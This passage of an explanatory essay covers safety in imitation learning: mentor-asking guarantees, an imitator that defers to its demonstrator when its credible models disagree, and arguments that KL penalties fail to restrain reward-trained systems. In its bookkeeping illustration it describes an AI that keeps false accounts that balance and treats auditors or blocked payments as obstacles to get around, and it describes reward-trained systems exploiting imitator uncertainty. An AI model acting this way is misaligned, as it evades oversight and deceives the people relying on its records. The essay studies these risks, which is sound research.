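Plaut and colleagues also give conditions under which asking does work. The mentor's policy must belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. Advice must also carry over between similar situations. If μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, and m(x) is what the mentor would do there, then for any two situations x and x′,

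|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for some fixed number L. Using the mentor's advice from a similar situation then adds only a little risk. Under these conditions, both the share of steps at which the learner asks and its extra chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, approach zero as the task gets longer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that a version of this goal that adds up losses can also describe the total amount of irreversible damage, rather than the chance of one disaster.

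The condition on similar situations holds only if the distance measure reflects the differences that matter, such as whether the company has already paid a made-up supplier.

Imitation may still offer some protection, because people often take precautions before an irreversible step. If the bookkeeper in the recordings always asks for a second signature on large transfers, the imitator can learn the habit even if no recorded transfer goes wrong. The habit helps only when the imitator recognises that a step is irreversible. A company can also make fewer steps irreversible, for instance by holding every payment for a day.

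### Failing at the task and departing from human values

Most of the experiments on error recovery measured whether a system finished its task, not whether its aims stayed close to human ones. The table shows how an imitator might finish the bookkeeping job while its aim drifts from keeping true accounts to keeping accounts that merely balance.

| | Aims for true accounts | Aims only for accounts that balance |
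|---|---|---|
| Repairs its errors | Correct accounts | False accounts that balance, with each new gap quickly covered |
| Does not repair its errors | Wrong accounts, which may not balance | False accounts with gaps that an auditor can find |

The imitator that repairs its errors but has the wrong aim is the most worrying of the four. It may treat an auditor's question or a blocked payment as an obstacle to get around. Good recovery helps a system achieve whatever it aims for, so progress on long tasks doesn't show that agents are becoming safer. Poor recovery isn't evidence of bad aims either. A robot that keeps pressing a part that won't fit has failed at its task, but its aim is still one a person could have.

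### Asking a person when predictions diverge

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that hands control back to the demonstrator when it is unsure what she would do. It never stops learning, and it doesn't need a world that resets after each attempt.

1. The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight. Whenever she chooses an action, models that predicted it gain weight.
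2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the credible ones. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any credible model gives that action, and acts with those probabilities.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

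Suppose two credible models predict what the bookkeeper does with an unmatched invoice. One gives a 70% chance that she calls the supplier and a 30% chance that she posts the invoice. The other gives 40% and 60%. The imitator calls the supplier 40% of the time, posts the invoice 30% of the time, and asks her the remaining 30% of the time. If one model gave a 100% chance that she calls and the other a 100% chance that she posts, the imitator would always ask.

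This directly addresses states the human never demonstrated. If the imitator had invented a supplier, the credible models would probably disagree about what the bookkeeper would do next. That disagreement would reveal the problem, so the imitator would ask her and she would correct it.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks the demonstrator less and less often. If the true model of the demonstrator has starting weight w, it stays among the credible models throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would have had no chance of taking in that situation, because one credible model is enough to rule an action out.

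The guarantee is much weaker for events that the demonstrator might cause, however rarely. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that an event unlikely enough under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator. But even with only two possible actions and the most favourable constants, their formula limits the imitator's chance of causing an event to 1% over 100 steps only if the demonstrator's chance is less than one in 10^180.

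The imitator did far better than these bounds in a small simulation, where it took over from a travel agent who recommended restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specified four features, such as whether the restaurant had a Michelin star, and a client would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching what they wanted. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. The simulation was run 20 times for 32,768 steps each, and about three eighths of the steps involved a request. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left.

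The proofs assume, as in the travel agent example, that the imitator's list includes the true model of the person it imitates. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model will always differ somewhat from a real person. If every credible model shares an error, they may all predict the same wrong action, and the imitator won't ask for help. The designers also have to choose α without knowing w. A smaller α makes the imitator safer but allows more questions. The results about whole runs also assume that the world responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it.

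The guarantees also compare the imitator with the demonstrator, not with the right answer. If the imitator asks the bookkeeper about the insurance premium, she'll give the same wrong answer as before. She also has to be available at every step where the imitator might need her, which could be hard if it works a thousand times faster than she does.

### What rewarded recovery costs

Trial-and-error training has so far been better than imitation at teaching language models to correct their own mistakes. But it rewards results, so it can reinforce actions that no person would take. Developers often limit this by penalizing the model for moving too far from the original imitator, as Kumar and colleagues did when they trained a model to revise its answers.

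*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a penalty may not control an advanced system. An imitator can't be certain what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it gives some probability even to actions that person would never take. A system trained for reward can exploit that uncertainty.

The penalty is based on the logarithm of how many times more likely the system makes an action than the imitator does. If the imitator gives a strange action a probability of one in a trillion, making it certain incurs a penalty of 27.6. If the imitator is unsure and gives the same action one in a thousand, the penalty is only 6.9, which a large enough reward could outweigh. The system might even enter undemonstrated situations deliberately, as well as by mistake, because the penalty for unusual actions is smaller there.

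Cohen, Bengio and colleagues support the argument with a proof and an experiment in which they trained a language model with rewards. They say current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, but that the experiment suggests the theory may matter in practice. They propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the one that asks for help, so that the system avoids anything the person might not do. In an online summary, Cohen and colleagues say this approach is still computationally intractable and needs approximations.

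A participant in the discussion of that summary questioned whether staying close to human behaviour is the right goal. People can judge some results well, such as winning a chess game or curing malaria, even when they would never have taken the same steps themselves. That is a good reason to use rewards where people can check the whole result, including its side effects. The argument is weaker for bookkeeping, because false accounts can also balance.

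The more reward training a system receives, the more of the human bound it can lose. Suppose developers have an imitator write 16 answers and keep the best one. This makes any particular answer at most 16 times as likely, so an answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance remains extremely unlikely. But if they train the imitator to produce its selected answers and repeat the process ten times, the factor can reach 16^10, or about a trillion, and an answer that the original imitator would almost never have given could become the usual one.

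Developers can avoid this by having people demonstrate how to recover from the imitator's own mistakes, as in DAgger and RaC. The system still learns only from what people do, but the demonstrations take more of their time. Developers could also use rewards only to train a separate alarm that detects errors, and leave the repair to a person or an imitator. The alarm could still miss errors or stop work unnecessarily, but training it would not reward the imitator for finding new ways to finish the task.
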